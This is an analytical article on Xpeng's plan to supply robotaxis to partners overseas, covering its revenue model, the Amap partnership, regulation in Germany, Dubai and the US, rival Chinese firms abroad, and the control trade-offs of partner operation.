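Xpeng expects to earn money from hardware sales, technology services and a commission, Monika reported. It hasn't published prices, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose Xpeng sells a robotaxi for 50,000 yuan more than it costs to build, charges 1,000 yuan a month for the driving software, and takes 10% of fares worth 600 yuan a day. Over five years it would earn 50,000 yuan from the hardware, 60,000 from the software and about 110,000 from the commission.

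If the car had passengers half as often, the commission would fall to about 55,000 yuan, while the other two amounts would stay the same. A large commission therefore gives Xpeng a reason to help its partners succeed. It also gives Xpeng a reason to keep cars running when the weather is too bad for them to be out, though the partner has an even stronger reason because it earns the other 90%.

Selling technology can be much more profitable than selling cars. In the third quarter of 2026, Xpeng's gross margin was 67.1% on services and other business and 13.1% on cars, according to Gasgoo. The services margin is a poor guide to what robotaxi services would earn, though, because carbon credits drove much of that quarter's growth in services revenue, and supporting a fleet of driverless cars day and night would cost more than selling carbon credits. The margin also fell by eight percentage points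 from the previous quarter because Xpeng had completed less development work for clients.

Xpeng has some experience as a supplier. Volkswagen sells two models in China that it developed with Xpeng. One of them, the Zhongyu 08, left the production line in March with two Turing chips and Xpeng's driver assistance as standard. So Xpeng can fit its system into another company's product and support it afterwards. But Volkswagen's customers still supervise from the driver's seat, and Volkswagen has far more engineers to check a supplier's work than a typical taxi company.

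### Amap and the unnamed platforms

Xpeng has named only one robotaxi partner, Amap, the digital mapping arm of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Xpeng called it the robotaxi's "first global ecosystem partner" in November 2025. Amap's app also lets people book rides from other companies. Li and Hall (2025), in *Xpeng teams up with Alibaba’s Amap to launch robotaxi service*, reported that Xpeng's cars would join this platform and that the two companies would build a global network, but gave no timeframe.

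Through Amap, a new service can reach passengers without persuading them to install another app. Amap could also use its traffic data to predict where people will want rides. But Pony.ai and WeRide were already on the platform, so Xpeng would compete with them there for passengers. Xpeng used its own mini-program when it gave the first outside riders access in October 2026.

Amap covers more than 200 countries and regions and offers ride-hailing in over 50, according to Yicai Global's *Xpeng Robotaxis Join China's Largest Ride-Hailing Platform Amap*. Xpeng couldn't necessarily operate everywhere Amap offers ride-hailing. Amap can show a passenger in Milan a nearby car, but someone else has to own, park and clean the car and hold the permit.

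Xpeng is still only in talks with potential partners abroad. In October it was in discussions with several European mobility platforms, and on 25 November with several global ones. It named none of them. These talks don't show that a deal is close, because a ride-hailing platform has good reason to talk to every robotaxi maker, if only to get a better price from the one it chooses. A firm deal would specify a city, a number of cars and a start date.

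### YOYO-01 and the small owner

Xpeng has not disclosed the price of YOYO-01, its purpose-built robotaxi due in 2027, or whether it has a steering wheel. EconoTimes' *XPeng Targets 2027 Global Robotaxi Launch Amid Overseas Expansion* (2026) says that YOYO-01 is already undergoing Level 4 trials, but those trials are probably of the GX robotaxi, since Xpeng has announced trials only of its service, which uses the GX.

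For a partner abroad, YOYO-01 may be cheaper to run than the GX and easier for passengers to get into, but it will start without a safety record. Xpeng had to begin road testing again when it replaced the G9 with the GX, and a foreign regulator could reasonably ask for new tests of YOYO-01. A cautious partner would start with the GX, which will have been on the road for at least a year by 2027 and which an employee can drive away if it gets stuck.

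Xpeng also wants smaller customers. In November 2025 it planned a kind of franchise in which buyers of at least 30 robotaxis could run a small business in a Chinese town or city, Inside China Auto reported. A year later He Xiaopeng presented a plan to let individuals and very small firms earn money from the cars where the law allows, according to 快科技.

At the rough estimate of 250,000 yuan per car, 30 cars would cost 7.5 million yuan, or about $1 million. That is a large sum for a small business, so allowing people to own one or two cars would greatly widen the market. It would also shift risk from Xpeng to the owners. If a city had too many robotaxis, an owner would still have a loan to repay after Xpeng had been paid for the hardware.

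An owner with one car can't staff a remote desk around the clock or keep a spare camera in stock, so Xpeng or a larger partner would have to provide these services for many owners. The owner would then mostly be an investor, and should ask how many rides the car is guaranteed, who decides when it needs repair, and whether anyone would buy it back.

### Starting in a new city

A partner needs approval for the vehicle, the roads and the taxi service before its cars can carry passengers. It also has to test the cars locally, and the driving model may need to learn different road signs and driving habits. TechNode's *XPENG targets 2027 European launch for advanced driver-assistance system* (2026) reports a claim by Liu Xianming, who leads Xpeng's general intelligence centre, that the company adapted its consumer driver assistance from one European country to another in about two weeks, using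 roughly one ten-thousandth of the data needed to train the underlying model.

Xpeng said in 2025 that VLA 2.0 was trained on nearly 100 million clips. One ten-thousandth of that is 10,000 clips, or about 83 hours of driving if each lasts half a minute. That could be enough for the model to learn what a French roundabout looks like, and adapting it may take two weeks. Proving that it drives safely will take far longer. To show that the car was no worse than an average American driver, Xpeng would need more than three million kilometres without an injury crash, and 83 hours at 30 km/h covers only 2,500.

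Remote staff could in principle work from Guangzhou. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a message to Frankfurt and back would take at least 90 milliseconds, a delay that hardly matters to someone advising a stationary car. Language matters more, because if a passenger in Frankfurt faints, the employee must understand a fellow passenger's German and call a local ambulance.

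A partner could use Xpeng's existing garages for maintenance. The company has more than 1,300 sales and service outlets in 83 countries and regions, according to *Chinese EV Maker Xpeng Is Poised to Top 100,000 Overseas Sales* (2026). That averages only about 16 per market, and some may only sell cars. The consumer GX received more than 5,000 orders within a month of its launch in the Middle East and Africa, so garages there will have reason to stock its parts. Repair delays matter more for a robotaxi than for a private car because it loses fares while it is out of service.

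Insurance may be expensive at first because insurers will have no local crash record to work from. A partner could ask Xpeng to cover some of the early cost, which would also test Xpeng's confidence in its cars.

The cars film everyone they pass, so the partner must also find out where it may store the recordings. European privacy law restricts sending personal data to China. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined the video app TikTok €530 million in a case about such transfers. If Xpeng couldn't send unedited recordings to China, it might have to train on servers in Europe or blur faces and number plates before sending them. Either would slow its efforts to learn from mistakes abroad.

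Finally, firefighters and police need a phone number that someone answers immediately, so that they don't lose time during a fire working out whether to call the taxi company or Xpeng in Guangzhou. They also need instructions for stopping the car, cutting its high-voltage power and moving it. The partner should practise all of this with them before the first ride.

### Germany

Germany's 2021 law for Level 4 cars divides approval into steps that fit a supplier and a partner fairly well. The manufacturer applies to the federal motor transport authority, the KBA, for an operating permit for the vehicle. It has to show that the car can drive within its operating area without a driver, come to a safe stop by itself and resist hacking. The company that keeps the cars then asks the relevant state's authorities to approve the roads it wants to use. Only then can it register the cars for driverless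 service.

The law also requires a "technical supervisor", a remote assistant who can switch off the car and approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. If Xpeng's "cloud takeover" instead means that staff steer the car from a desk, a separate regulation on remote driving, in force since December 2025, would apply. Xpeng would therefore have to tell German officials exactly what its remote staff can do, which it hasn't yet told the public.

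The company that keeps the cars must maintain them, arrange the supervision and store data about incidents, including the car's position, its speed and the delay on its mobile connection. It must also insure the technical supervisor. If a robotaxi injures a pedestrian, the pedestrian can claim from the keeper and its insurer without proving that anyone made a mistake. The insurer can then pursue Xpeng if the car was defective. The European Union's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, make this easier by treating software as a product.

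Under these rules, an injured person knows whom to claim against first, but the partner is responsible for a driving model it didn't write and can't inspect. A German taxi company should therefore insist on access to the driving data after every crash, because it would otherwise depend on Xpeng for the evidence to support a claim against Xpeng.

### Driver assistance in Europe

Xpeng's Navigation Guided Pilot (NGP) has begun its first large public test in Europe, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Presents XPENG AI ENGINEERING, Opens Smart Vehicle and Physical AI Partnerships* (2026). NGP, a separate product from the robotaxi, is a Level 2 system for private cars that can follow a route through city streets. Gu hopes to get permission and begin delivering it abroad in the first half of 2027, 孙 reported.

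UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems". The driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible, and the car has to warn drivers who stop paying attention. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat can't meet these requirements. He Xiaopeng has made the regulation sound more significant than it is. In June he said new amendments to it would become mandatory in the European Union within six months, and Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng* (2026) summed up the result as autonomous driving being able to enter the EU legally from late 2026.

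Approval for NGP would therefore show that European officials accept how the system works with a human driver, including how it keeps the driver alert. They wouldn't have examined whether the car can handle a broken steering motor without the driver's help. The rules that matter for the robotaxi are the international ones for fully automated driving, which Xpeng has helped draft at WP.29, the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations.

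The tests still help because they provide recordings of European trams, cycle lanes and narrow old streets. Xpeng expects Europe to account for at least half of its overseas car sales, and if thousands of owners use NGP there in 2027, it will find many faults before a robotaxi encounters them. Xpeng could then reasonably tell a regulator that its model had been used on European roads, as long as it didn't present supervised kilometres as driverless ones.

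### Dubai

In Dubai, a company can deal mainly with one agency instead of a federal office and a state government. Under a 2023 law, the emirate's Roads and Transport Authority licenses automated vehicles, tests them and decides where they may run. The partner, as operator, would have to insure and maintain the cars. As in Germany, it would also be the first to compensate people the cars injure, and it could then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

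The same authority wants a quarter of all journeys in the city to be driverless by 2030. That makes it helpful to companies like Xpeng, but like Guangzhou's industry bureau, it supervises companies it wants to attract. Approval in Dubai would be good evidence that Xpeng can work with a foreign regulator, but weaker evidence of safety unless the authority published the number of crashes and kilometres driven.

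The roads there are wide, modern and mostly dry, which suits a car that relies on cameras, though dust and low sun can interfere with the cameras. Xpeng would also need separate permission in Abu Dhabi, about an hour and a half away by road, because each emirate licenses its own services.

Dubai looks more likely than Germany to host the first overseas trial. But a German approval would be more useful, because officials elsewhere in Europe could learn from the KBA's examination of the car.

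### Why the United States is closed

The US Commerce Department issued a rule in January 2025 that bans connected-car technology from companies with close ties to China or Russia. The department fears that such companies could collect data about Americans or interfere with cars remotely. The ban on software, which includes software for automated driving at Level 3 and above, begins with model year 2027, and the ban on communications hardware begins with model year 2030.

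Xpeng can't get around the US rule on connected cars by finding an American partner, because the rule covers driving software as well as complete cars. A ride-hailing company couldn't install VLA 2.0 even in an American-built vehicle. Opening a factory in the United States wouldn't help either, because the ban on selling connected cars also depends on who controls the manufacturer. Companies may apply for an exemption, but a Chinese carmaker whose cars would film American streets all day is unlikely to get one.

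American companies can still work with Chinese developers outside the United States. Uber, for example, offers WeRide's robotaxis in Abu Dhabi. But a global platform that wants one supplier for every market can't choose Xpeng, and other governments may copy the American rule. A partner that buys 500 cars with a working life of five years or more is betting that its government won't ban their software during that time.

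### Rivals already abroad

Xpeng's Chinese competitors are well ahead overseas. In November 2025, WeRide and Uber began offering the public fully driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi. By October 2026, Pony.ai was testing its newest robotaxi in Manchester, its second British city, and planned a pilot in Kazakhstan with NVIDIA and the ride-hailing company inDrive.

| Company | Place | Stage | Date of the step |
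|---|---|---|---|
| WeRide | Abu Dhabi | Paid rides with no staff on board, through Uber | November 2025 |
| WeRide | Near Zurich | Permit for driverless tests | November 2025 |
| Baidu | Dubai | Permit for driverless tests | January 2026 |
| Baidu | Eastern Switzerland | Service planned with the bus company PostBus | Announced October 2025 |
| Pony.ai | Manchester | Road tests | October 2026 |
| Pony.ai | Kazakhstan | Planned pilot with inDrive and NVIDIA | October 2026 |
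| Xpeng | No city named | Talks, with trials planned for 2027 | November 2026 |

The older entries show how early these companies started, not how large their services are now. A permit or a planned pilot means much less than a paid service, and companies like to cite the number of countries they are in because a single test car is enough to add one. WeRide was already offering paid rides without staff abroad in 2025, which Xpeng hopes to do in China in 2027.

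Like Xpeng, WeRide and Baidu work with partners abroad. In Abu Dhabi, WeRide provides the technology, Uber brings in the passengers, and a local company looks after the cars. Baidu's partner in Switzerland is a bus company that already knows the country's roads and officials. Xpeng's main advantage is that it designs and builds the whole car and already sells cars in many of these countries. It also has manufacturing arrangements in Austria, Malaysia and Indonesia, which could eventually shorten the wait for parts, though it has announced no plans to build robotaxis there.

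Xpeng's main disadvantage is its late start. A city may license only a few robotaxi companies at first, and the large platforms have already chosen some of their suppliers. Xpeng may find it easier to approach cities its rivals have passed over, or taxi companies that worry about Uber and want their own robotaxi fleets.

### Less capital and less control

The best argument for supplying the system to partners is that Xpeng would struggle to pay for a large fleet of its own. At 250,000 yuan each, 10,000 robotaxis would cost 2.5 billion yuan, almost as much as Xpeng spent on research and development in the third quarter of 2026, when it lost 870 million yuan. Xpeng would also need depots and staff in dozens of cities. Partners could spread the expense and would know their own cities better.

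Xpeng has less control over the cars when partners operate them. If a partner is short of cleaners, the cameras may stay dirty for days, and Xpeng doesn't supervise that work. If Xpeng found a dangerous fault in its driving model on a Friday afternoon, the partner might prefer to wait until Monday to pull 500 cars off the road, to avoid losing the fares from its busiest night.

Aviation has a similar division between the companies that build aircraft and those that fly them. But aviation authorities can ground a model everywhere within hours, airlines must follow detailed maintenance schedules, and independent investigators publish what they find after a crash. Robotaxis don't yet have an equivalent system that covers many countries, so contracts will have to provide some of these safeguards.

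A good contract would let either Xpeng or its partner stop the cars at once, without having to compensate the other if it acted in good faith. It would set a deadline for installing safety updates, give the partner a copy of the driving data after a crash, and name one company to pay injured people before the two argue about blame. It should also prevent a partner from extending the operating area on its own, such as by sending cars onto a motorway at a customer's request.

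Xpeng would also learn less from each ride a partner runs. When a passenger in Guangzhou complains that the car stopped on the wrong side of a busy road, Xpeng's own staff can change the pick-up point the next day. A partner might keep the same complaint to itself or use it in negotiations with Xpeng. Supplying others is still probably the right choice for a carmaker of Xpeng's size, but it should keep running its own fleet in Guangzhou for years, even at a modest loss, to find problems before its customers do.
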